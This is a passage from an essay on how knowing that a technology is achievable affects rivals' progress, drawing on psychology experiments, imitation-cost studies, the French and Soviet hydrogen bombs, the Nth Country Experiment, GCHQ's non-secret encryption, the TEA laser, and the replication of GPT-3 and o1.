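People don't adjust very precisely, though. In *Departures from optimal stopping in an anagram task*, the researchers told people the chance that an anagram had no solution, and calculated when each person should give up. Their actual stopping times did not correlate with the best ones, and in some conditions people went on too long. In the five experiments of *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, most students kept working on a problem that had no solution. Students this persistent would gain little from hearing that a solution exists. But they were risking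 only a little of their own time, and a funder paying for another year of failed experiments is probably less patient.

News can also make people less persistent. In *On the prospect of knowing* (2017), Risko, Huh and colleagues gave students anagrams and told some of them that they would receive the answers after giving up. Over four experiments, they found that this promise could make students give up sooner. A laboratory that expects its rival to publish the method might also decide to wait.

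Knowing that a capability is achievable might also make each trial more likely to succeed, which the model leaves out. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, describe a well-established effect in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage: when targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and decide more quickly that there is nothing there. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of the targets when half the displays contained one and 40% when a tenth did, after a correction for false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* suggests that people's attention drifts more often when they rarely find anything.

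Researchers may behave similarly. An engineer who doubts that a capability is possible might accept a failed run as the answer, while one who knows it exists looks for the bug. If the chance of recognising the right approach rose from 0.40 to 0.58, the average search would fall from 20.5 trials to 12.7, a 38% saving even with no clue about which direction to try. This is only suggestive, since looking at a screen is very different from months of research, but it is the best case I can make for a saving close to Wiener's half among people who would have persisted anyway.

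### What a false report costs

Bostrom left false information out of his catalogue of hazards, but Wiener's meaningless messages are a reminder that a report of success can be wrong. Suppose that none of the ten approaches works, and that the capability would be worth 100 trials. Without any news, the laboratory stops after ten trials. If a false report raises its estimate from 0.3 to 0.9, it goes through the list six times before giving up. The report therefore wastes fifty more trials, half of what the capability would have been worth, and a laboratory that trusted it completely would never stop.

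A false report that a particular approach works is easier to expose than a false report that the capability exists. If a laboratory is 90% sure that one approach works, four failed trials are enough to make it think the approach probably doesn't. After a false report of existence, it takes forty failed trials to reach the same level of doubt, because the laboratory has to test each of the ten approaches four times.

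Psychologists have deliberately given people false existence proofs. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an experimenter solved a tracing puzzle in front of each participant, then gave the participant one that had no solution. Three participants were still working on it when the experimenter stopped them after thirty minutes.

Galileo used old reports of marvels to argue that being certain of a result does little to help someone reproduce it. If it helped so much, he wrote, his critics should study history and rebuild the flying dove of Archytas, or the mirror with which Archimedes lit fires at a great distance. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because some of those marvels may never have existed, and failing to rebuild them wouldn't show that true reports are useless.

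A developer that has rolled back a model may be especially vulnerable to false reports, since it can't retest the old result if it has deleted the weights. A team that remembered only a lucky score, like the ones Owen and Bye describe, could spend months trying to recover an improvement that never existed.

### What imitators save in practice

In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield and his co-authors published the first empirical study of the cost of imitating new products. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* later summarised the study, which covered 48 products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The ratios varied widely. For about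 half the products, imitation took either less than 40% as long as the original innovation or longer than the original.

These savings look small, given that an imitator who can examine a finished product usually knows much more than that it exists. In the search model, knowing only the direction saves 87% of the trials. But Mansfield counted everything from applied research to building the plant and starting sales, and an imitator needs a plant too. If search took about a third of the innovator's time, cutting that third by 87% would shorten the whole project by about 30%, which matches Mansfield's average.

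All 48 products had also reached the market, so the sample leaves out projects that firms abandoned or never began because they doubted the product was possible. Knowing that it was possible would have made the most difference to those projects.

For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation. Often the innovator was ahead because long experience with related products had given it know-how that patents do not reveal. Wiener had made a similar point about military secrets, arguing that an enemy who missed the informal discussion around a result could not evaluate or use it.

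Patents did little to stop imitators. Within four years, competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented products, and the firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret. Competitors could see that these two products existed but still had to find out how to make them.

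## 1950s to 1970s: cases in which rivals knew different amounts

In the 1950s and 1960s, French physicists knew that the hydrogen bomb existed but still had to find out how to make one. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. It can be hundreds of times more powerful than the fission bombs of 1945. The United States tested the first one on November 1, 1952.

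### The French hydrogen bomb

France tested a fission bomb in February 1960 and a hydrogen bomb eight and a half years later, on August 24, 1968. The four countries that had already tested a hydrogen bomb had all taken less time to get from one to the other. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) gives just over seven years for the United States, about four and a half for Britain, four for the Soviet Union and less than three for China. Pierre Billaud ran the French weapons laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, until 1966, and much of the article is his recollection.

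By 1965 his team knew much more than that a hydrogen bomb could be built. They knew which fuel foreign hydrogen bombs used and understood the reactions, and they had American computers more powerful than any available in the late 1940s. From tips and magazines such as *Aviation Week*, they also knew roughly the size, weight and power of the American weapons at NATO bases. Billaud recalls that these clues were too cryptic to use. The figures gave the team reason to doubt one line of French work, which led to enormous devices that couldn't have been made into usable weapons, but didn't help them find a better approach.

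The team also lacked official support. The Defence Ministry, worried about the cost, refused to fund research on the hydrogen bomb. In 1962, when a minister mentioned 1970 as a possible test date, President Charles de Gaulle wondered about going faster but did not insist. In 1965 he realised that China would probably have a hydrogen bomb before France, and in January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968. French leaders had known for years that hydrogen bombs worked, but de Gaulle did not insist on speed until he expected to fall behind China.

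Unlike the French programme, the American one started without any assurance that a hydrogen bomb was possible. According to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017), nobody knew how to build one when President Truman ordered it in January 1950. The physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the key idea in the spring of 1951, and the first test followed in November 1952. In France, de Gaulle demanded a hydrogen bomb in January 1966, scientists found the same idea in April 1967, and the test took place in August 1968. Both countries took about fifteen months to find the idea, and the whole effort took 31 months in France and 33 in the United States.

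Knowing that the bomb was possible does not seem to have made the French much faster. It may have made up for some disadvantages, since the ministry still gave them no budget for the work and the government kept threatening to dismiss their managers. Billaud had to leave Limeil in 1966. The Americans had also studied the problem for several years before Truman's order.

### What the British hint was worth

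Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, set out the key idea in early April 1967, in a short paper that built on a report Billaud had written in January. Few of Carayol's colleagues took much notice. Luc Dagens, who led the research on fusion, said the idea must work but went on with two designs of his own. Billaud also reacted coolly, which he says he greatly regrets. On September 4 and 5, the new head of research, Jean Viard, held a meeting at Valduc in Burgundy and decided to test all three designs in the summer of 1968.

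Two weeks later the French military attaché in London brought home a brief technical message from Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s. The message contained no drawings or calculations, but when four officials met to discuss it, one of them said at once that it showed Carayol's design was the right one. Within two days the managers had redirected the whole programme towards that design. They also planned a third device in case the British had misled them, but never needed to test it.

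Billaud estimates that Cook's message saved one or two months. Carayol's design was already on the test schedule, and Billaud thinks the first calculations would soon have shown that the other two designs were inefficient. He had some reason to understate the hint's value, because he wanted to settle who deserved credit for the bomb and his own work had prepared the way for Carayol's. But his estimate is plausible because, as in the search model, a laboratory that is already trying all its approaches at once gains little calendar time from learning which one works.

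The saving may have been larger if the British also influenced the Valduc decision. Cook had told the attaché that the French should look for something simpler, and Viard knew in the first months of 1967 that a British physicist was taking an interest. Billaud does not say whether the advice had reached Viard by September.

The timing of Cook's message mattered a great deal. If it had come in May, while Carayol's paper was lying unused, it might have saved another four months. Billaud thinks that if it had come before Carayol wrote the paper, his colleagues would have struggled to understand it and might have suspected a trick. The message was direction knowledge, but it was useful mainly because the French already had the right idea and did not know it was right.

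Cook's reasons for helping are less clear. Billaud and Journé have almost no doubt that he acted with official approval, to improve Britain's chances of joining the Common Market, which de Gaulle opposed. A member of the British parliament had already suggested in July 1966 that sharing nuclear information with France might help Britain join, but the Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, refused to pursue the idea (Hansard, 1966).

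### The disputed Soviet route

Billaud and Journé count four years for the Soviet Union, ending with a bomb tested on August 12, 1953, that worked differently from the American one. Its designers called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry. It released as much energy as 400,000 tons of TNT, about a twenty-fifth of the American test of 1952, and proved very hard to enlarge. The first Soviet record of Teller and Ulam's idea dates from January 1954, fourteen months after the American test, and a bomb based on it exploded on November 22, 1955. Soviet physicists called it the Third Idea and associated it with Andrei Sakharov, but they were unsure who had thought of it.

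This vagueness has encouraged suspicion that the idea came from abroad. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) started the argument in *The H-Bomb* by asking who had really given away the secret. When they asked Hans Bethe whether fallout from the American test could have tipped off the Soviets, he instantly said yes, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. Carson Mark, who took over from Bethe at Los Alamos, doubted that anyone could deduce the design from the debris. Teller thought Sakharov clever enough to have invented it without help. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) describes a later book that blamed a spy at Los Alamos. Historians called the book's case sketchy but worth investigating.

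*On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996) gives the Soviet designers' own version. Yulii Khariton, the scientific head of the weapons programme, acknowledged that the first Soviet fission bomb was a copy of an American one. But he insisted that the hydrogen bomb was home-grown, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. His admission about the fission bomb makes his claim about the hydrogen bomb somewhat more credible.

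Wellerstein and Geist also found nothing in declassified documents to suggest that Soviet scientists knew how the American bombs worked. Even after developing their own version, the scientists were unsure whether the American one used the same principle, which would be odd if they had copied it. Wellerstein and Geist add that Sakharov later became a dissident, and that the security services could have discredited him by crediting the bomb to their spies.

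Soviet physicists had received a relevant hint years earlier but made little of it. Klaus Fuchs had passed on details of American work up to 1946, including his own scheme, which used an early form of one of the two main principles. German Goncharov, a veteran of the Soviet project, explained in Physics Today why this did not lead to an earlier discovery. A December 1950 report by Khariton shows that the team believed it had already solved the problem Fuchs's scheme addressed, by another method. The people who received Cook's message, by contrast, already had the matching idea on paper.

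The American test may still have helped by showing that a far more powerful bomb was possible. An explosion that size was impossible to hide, and nine months later the Sloika's yield showed how far behind the Soviet design was. But the designers kept trying to build a larger Sloika until 1955, so this news hadn't convinced them that they were on the wrong path. Wellerstein and Geist think the designers may have reached the Third Idea by looking for a way around the Sloika's main weakness. If so, the Soviet physicists learned from the Americans that such a bomb was possible, and their own failures showed them which direction to take.

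### The Nth Country Experiment

While French physicists were trying to build a hydrogen bomb, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, was testing how far a few people could get with a fission bomb without secret information. National Security Archive (2025), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes the project. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might acquire nuclear weapons after the first few.

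In the spring of 1964 Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use anything in the open literature, and could ask for unclassified computing and technical help. An informal committee supervised them but communicated with them only in writing, to avoid giving anything away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". They could have learned from such a reaction whether an approach was right or wrong, much as the French learned from Cook's message.

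Livermore had expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a rough design by the end of 1965 and completed their final draft report in December 1966, after three person-years of work. They chose the more difficult of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it interested them more. They believed they could have finished the other type much sooner, and two reviewers remarked that a real government might prefer quick results.

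Nobody built the bomb, so the laboratory assessed the design in April 1967 instead of testing it. James Frank, a weapons designer who edited the project's report, later told Dobson that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Fulton also called it a workable design by three young physicists working part-time in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, an internal State Department memorandum.

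The physicists wrote that their predecessors at Los Alamos had more people and experience, but that they themselves had two advantages. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had a large literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. The experiment can't show how much each advantage helped, because Livermore did not set up a second team that had the same literature but did not know a bomb could be built.

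The published literature probably helped Dobson and his colleagues more than knowing that a bomb could work. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg also knew that a bomb had worked, but he lacked two decades of published measurements and still did not understand what limits the force of the explosion. Dobson and his colleagues saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it, although three countries had already exploded one. They knew that fission and hydrogen bombs both worked, but they had detailed information about which approach to take only for the fission bomb.

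Building a bomb also takes more than a design. The report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. Frank told officials that many people after the war had believed in a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He said that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the work, he suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American PhD physicists.

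### Ellis's proof and Cocks's method

In each of the bomb cases, the rivals knew that somebody had built a working weapon. Staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, instead had a theoretical proof that people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. In the late 1960s, two parties had to share a key before they could communicate secretly. According to *Non-secret encryption*, a textbook account, distributing these keys was a major problem for the British armed forces. In 1969 James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, had the idea that the two parties might not need to share a secret at all.

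Ellis built on an older American scheme for telephones, in which the receiver adds noise to the line and later subtracts it, so the sender does not need a key. In a report of January 1970 he showed that a similar scheme could work for digital messages. He imagined three enormous tables of jumbled numbers, which anybody could own. The receiver picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and gives the sender the entry found there. The sender uses that entry and the second table to encrypt the message, and the receiver decrypts it with the third table and the secret number. An eavesdropper would have to work back from the entry to the secret number, which would take far too long if the table were large enough.

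In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls this an existence proof, but also a thoroughly impractical scheme. To make it practical, GCHQ needed to replace the tables with a calculation that anybody could do but only the receiver could reverse, and Ellis could not find one.

Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found a way to carry out Ellis's method soon after hearing about the idea. Cocks (1973) presented it as a possible implementation in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated November 20. The receiver picks two prime numbers, P and Q, such that P does not divide Q − 1 and Q does not divide P − 1, and gives the sender their product, N. The sender writes the message as numbers smaller than N, raises each one to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder.

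If P is 3 and Q is 5, for example, N is 15. To send the number 2, the sender calculates 2¹⁵ = 32,768, divides it by 15 and sends the remainder, 8. The receiver calculates 8³ = 512 and divides it by 15, which leaves the original message, 2, as the remainder. The receiver chose the power 3 because 3 × 15 is one more than 44, a multiple of both P − 1 and Q − 1. Anyone who knows P and Q can easily find such a power. An eavesdropper who knows only N would first have to split it into its two primes, which is extremely slow when they are large.

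Ellis had already stated every requirement, and the theorem behind Cocks's method dates from the eighteenth century. But Ellis's proof gave no clue about where to look for a suitable calculation, which helps explain the delay of almost four years. Its tables were deliberately jumbled, so studying them would not lead anyone to prime numbers. Cocks had been trained in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and Ellis had not. In the search model, the approach that worked was probably missing from Ellis's list and near the top of Cocks's.

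Secrecy made the problem less likely to reach somebody like Cocks. The same search took much less time outside GCHQ. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States in 1976 without knowing of the British work, as the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes. They too lacked a calculation of the kind Cocks had found, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same calculation as Cocks the following year. Their version became known as RSA. Luck may explain some of the difference, but anybody could read Diffie and Hellman's paper, while Ellis's remained secret until long after GCHQ disclosed the story in 1997.

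Knowing that a solution was possible therefore gave GCHQ a well-defined question, but nobody answered it until someone with the right background worked on it. A second answer came quickly after Cocks found the first. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson proposed another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, which cites both earlier papers. By then Williamson knew from Ellis's proof that a solution was possible, and from Cocks's work that number theory could supply the calculation.

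### The laser that nobody could build from the journals

Cocks's method fits on a page, and a competent mathematician can use it after reading that page. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied the TEA laser, which was harder to reproduce. It is a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure, and other laboratories had reached no more than about half that pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in January 1970. Most British scientists heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist*, and the first full journal article appeared in June.

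The laser was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He visited all of them, and later five in North America that had supplied them with information. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded with written sources alone, though several had tried.

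The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Scientists twice tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built a laser, and failed both times. Another British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

Some authors held information back on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but never enough to let others do it. Visitors could ask questions, but their hosts did not always volunteer information the visitors hadn't asked about. The laboratories that failed had existence and direction knowledge but only part of a recipe, so their failures don't prove that a complete written recipe would have been useless.

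But the successful builders could not have written a complete recipe even if they had wanted to, because they did not fully understand their own lasers. One builder had four conflicting theories of how his worked. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they needed very precise machining, which one British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the first British laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the other two.

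Collins calls the missing part tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist Michael Polanyi for what people know how to do but haven't put into words, and perhaps cannot. By the time Collins wrote, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build a laser from it and first telephoned the authors to check the measurements. After the call, the laboratory changed the electrode material.

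A laboratory could build the laser without contact with one that had already succeeded. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, and Collins accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything. Most of the other laboratories, though, started because of the news from Canada and got the general approach from journals, but still depended on people who had already made one work.

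Missing skills can delay a replication for much longer than they did here. In about 1980, Russian physicists measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists first managed to repeat the measurement in the summer of 1999, after several years of trying. He attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

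## 2020 to 2022: copying GPT-3

The TEA laser's builders could not have written down everything a copier needed. OpenAI came closer in May 2020, when it published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The paper describes its method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and took roughly a hundredth of the computation to train.

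Before GPT-3, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of examples to make it good at a new task. GPT-3 could often do a new task given ten to a hundred examples in its prompt, without further training. On one set of factual questions, it answered 30% correctly, compared with 4% for GPT-2.

Some researchers had noticed that doubling a model's size raised its score by only 1.5 points on a test that asks for the last word of a passage. They had concluded that growth by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". The best score before GPT-3 was 68%. GPT-3 reached 76% without examples and 86% with them.

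### How much of the recipe was public

The research direction that led to GPT-3 was public before GPT-3 showed that it worked. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its size, data and training computation grow. The relationship is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same proportion. Two of the researchers had predicted that a giant model would continue the trend, and GPT-3 did so over a further hundredfold increase in computation.

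Brown and colleagues also published much of their method. They listed the number of layers, the learning rate and the amount of text processed at each training step for eight sizes of model. They explained how they filtered their web pages and what share of the training text came from each source, though they identified two large collections of books only as "internet-based".

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights or training software. The lack of software was an obstacle because a model this large doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide it among many. The chipmaker NVIDIA largely filled this gap in April 2021 with a paper on dividing up such models and an improved version of Megatron-LM, its free training software.

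### Gopher, OPT-175B and an unfinished attempt

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier investigated how other organisations came to have models similar to GPT-3. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, using published papers and correspondence with researchers. For most of his estimates he gave a 90% interval, a range he thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

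Cottier called a model GPT-3-like if it generated text one token at a time, used all its weights for each token and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He counted a model as a replication only if it had the same design as the original, was trained from scratch and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests.

DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, was the first to produce a better model. It finished training the 280-billion-weight Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) announced Gopher a year later and reported that it beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where they could be compared.

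The seven months understate how long DeepMind took to build Gopher. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that the scaling work began soon after he arrived and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Counted from the start of that work, Gopher took a little over a year.

DeepMind also had to learn things that were not in OpenAI's paper. Rae and colleagues tried a memory-saving training algorithm that worked well at 1.4 billion weights but became less stable at 7.1 billion, a problem that trials on small models would not have revealed. They also stored Gopher's weights in a compact number format, and found only after the expensive training run that many weights had gone unchanged for long stretches because the adjustments were too small to register.

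Naver, a South Korean internet company, also announced a model of similar size in May 2021, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, did so in August. All of these developers changed something, such as the language or the size, rather than trying to make an exact copy.

A team at Meta was the first to report a successful copy. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. The team took the design and most of the settings from Brown and colleagues, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training.

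Meta's training run was still unstable. Several times the model's error shot up, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and resumed. They tried a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back. Failing hardware contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Meta published its code and a daily log of these problems, so the next team had fuller instructions than Meta had started with.

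OPT-175B may not have been a successful copy. Zhang and colleagues found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks when the prompt contained no examples, but did worse on average when the prompt included them. Cottier put the average shortfall at about 2%, just within his limit. After readers objected that OPT was much worse in practice, he added a note in January 2023 that it was very likely significantly less capable overall. He also wrote that he would probably no longer count it as a success. On that view, nobody who openly set out to copy GPT-3 had succeeded within 23 months.

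The work took much less time than the wait. Cottier estimates that Meta took 78 days to go from the start of the project to a trained model, and about four more months to publish. So the team must have started about sixteen months after the GPT-3 paper came out.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, was founded to copy GPT-3 but never managed to. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the collective's largest model, which had 20 billion weights and took about a sixth as much computation to train as GPT-3. EleutherAI trained it on 96 chips lent by a cloud company, whereas Meta had used 992 of a similar type.

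EleutherAI's paper contains the clearest evidence that OpenAI's settings saved another group from having to search for its own. Testing different settings on a model of this size was impractical, so the group started from OpenAI's. It chose a learning rate between those listed for models with 13 billion and 175 billion weights. Like the British laser builders, the group also learned from people who had already done it. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the group had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

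### Who lacked conviction and who lacked chips

DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Cottier concluded that they did not build one because they had not realised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with scale. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that Google clearly had the resources, but she was unsure it would have been a priority. He estimated that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM, while DeepMind, which had been paying more attention to scaling, took seven months.

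This fits the search model, but the evidence comes from only two companies and a few people's recollections. An outsider also can't easily tell whether a company doubted the idea or had other plans for its chips.

Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the copying most, ahead of donated computing power and free software. Much of the excitement came weeks after the paper, when people with access to GPT-3 began posting examples of its work on Twitter. The examples contained nothing about how to train such a model, and all the technical information was already available. Many people took notice only when they saw what the model could do.

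EleutherAI, one of the smaller groups, needed no persuading to copy GPT-3 but could not get enough chips. Cottier found that limited access to computing power held such groups back most, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train very large models. He estimated that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval 3 to 81). He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a company with more than $10 million in capital and a focus on machine learning, working alone or with academic or state partners.

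Money and skill could partly substitute for each other in replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories could have done it on a computing budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, four people with two years' experience between them might have managed it, because they could afford more failed attempts and less efficient training.

### How long it would have taken without the papers

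Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, another organisation would have taken about six months to either discover the laws or develop a model with GPT-3's abilities. His 90% interval ran from 1 to 18 months. He based this figure on his estimate of how much GPT-3's release had accelerated DeepMind's and Google's work, so the two estimates are not independent evidence.

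One of his reasons was that GPT-3 arrived early. He combined three estimates of when people would have expected a model trained with that much computation. The average trend for large models pointed to 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication. The same trend, adjusted because the biggest projects run ahead of the average, pointed to 2 months. A researcher who trained such models suggested about a year. He gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

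0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The answer depends heavily on how much weight each estimate gets, since the estimates range from 2 to 25 months. The timing of rivals' announcements is better evidence. Nobody else announced a GPT-3-like model for a year, and then several did. Such a project took roughly three months, so most of these teams probably started after hearing about GPT-3.

If DeepMind began work on Gopher in late 2019, the model took about 13 months. Without the news it would have taken about six months longer, so the news saved roughly a third of the time. Cottier's interval puts the saving anywhere from 7% to 58%. No one can say how much of it came just from knowing that scaling had worked, because DeepMind's researchers also learned most of the method from the papers, and Cottier could not separate the effects of publication, publicity and inside information.

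### What the copy cost

Cottier also estimated what OpenAI and Meta spent. His figures for money cover computing only, and the intervals are in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Share spent outside the final run | 76% | 72% |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
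| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The total fell about eightfold and the final run about sevenfold. Much of this came from Meta's better chips, which could do 2.5 times as many operations per second as OpenAI's at a similar rental price. Meta also seems to have kept its chips busier, reaching 47% of their maximum speed against a reported 21% for GPT-3, although companies may measure this differently. Together, the two improvements made each chip about 5.6 times as productive. Knowledge of GPT-3 did not contribute to the faster chips, but Meta's better use of them came partly from what engineers had learned and published since 2020.

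The cost of Meta's final run is the most reliable figure in the table. *LLaMA* (2023), a paper on a later Meta model, lists 809,472 chip-hours for OPT-175B, or 34 days on 992 chips. A cost of $1.7 million would mean $2.10 per chip-hour, which is a believable price. *BLOOM* (2022), a paper on another model of GPT-3's size, lists 1,287 megawatt-hours to train GPT-3 and 324 for OPT, which is also consistent with that cost.

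The estimated share spent outside the final run is much less reliable. Cottier had no accounts of the preliminary work at either company, so he assumed that each project's total computing cost was about three times that of its final run, with a range of two to five. The share stayed near three quarters because he used the same assumption for both companies. It therefore can't show how much searching Meta avoided by having OpenAI's settings.

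The copiers' own records suggest that work beyond the final training run took a smaller share of the total. Zhang and colleagues put the total for OPT at roughly twice the final run, counting experiments, downtime and smaller models. The BLOOM team's overhead was slightly lower. EleutherAI spent about a third of its computing on preliminary work, although Biderman said the group had already trained several smaller models and had probably been a bit lucky.

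Even the half of Meta's computation that fell outside the final run did not all go to searching. The company also trained eight smaller models, with about 120 billion weights in total, to release alongside the large one. If each processed as much text as the large model, they used about 69% as much computation as the final run. That would leave only about a third of a final run's computation for experiments and downtime.

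No comparable record exists for GPT-3, so estimating how much computation Meta saved by copying it requires a guess about OpenAI's preliminary work. A researcher at an AI company told Cottier that preliminary work almost certainly takes at least as much computation as the final run, and that ten times as much would not be shocking for a team learning from scratch. If Meta's preliminary work took a third as much computation as a final run, copying saved about two thirds of the preliminary computation if OpenAI had used one final run's worth, and 97% if it had used ten. Both figures exclude OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-2 and the scaling laws, which Meta also didn't have to repeat.

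Copying GPT-3 would still have been expensive even with a 97% saving on the search, because the copier would have had to pay for the final training run. That run alone would have cost Meta about $12 million with OpenAI's chips and software. A company repeating its own work after a rollback would have to pay the same amount for its final run.

The published recipe also used more computation than necessary. In March 2022 DeepMind published revised scaling laws, which imply that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated from these laws that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on about four times as much text as GPT-3, should match it with a third of the computation. Meta had finished training before the new laws appeared. By following OpenAI's proportions, its engineers avoided having to search for settings that worked, but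 they also repeated OpenAI's inefficient use of computation.

People who wanted to download a model better than GPT-3 had to wait even longer. In November 2022, thirty months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that no clearly better model was available for anyone to download. By December 2026, the best open models, which are Chinese, trail the best public models from American companies by only months. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so the gap in what each side can build is probably wider. The gap also depends on who can buy chips, who chooses to release weights, and how quickly developers learn from each other.

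## 2024 and 2025: reproducing OpenAI's o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its rivals got a blog post, whereas the teams that copied GPT-3 had a paper that listed most of OpenAI's settings. Four months after the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about the same as o1 in mathematics, and published a detailed account of how it had trained the model.

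### What OpenAI disclosed

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the day o1 came out, Willison traced the idea to a May 2022 paper that introduced the trick of asking a model to "think step by step".

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought better. The model had learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the first wasn't working. Its scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. Researchers call the second effect test-time scaling. With it, developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it write more.

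OpenAI's main example was the AIME, a competition for the best American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, its training data, the learning algorithm or exactly what was rewarded. It also hid the model's raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. But the post included a few complete chains of thought from o1-preview, the weaker version that went on sale that day.

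Outsiders therefore knew that the capability was achievable, since anyone could pay to try o1-preview. They also knew that OpenAI had applied reinforcement learning to long chains of thought, but not what it had rewarded or how it had found good chains to learn from.

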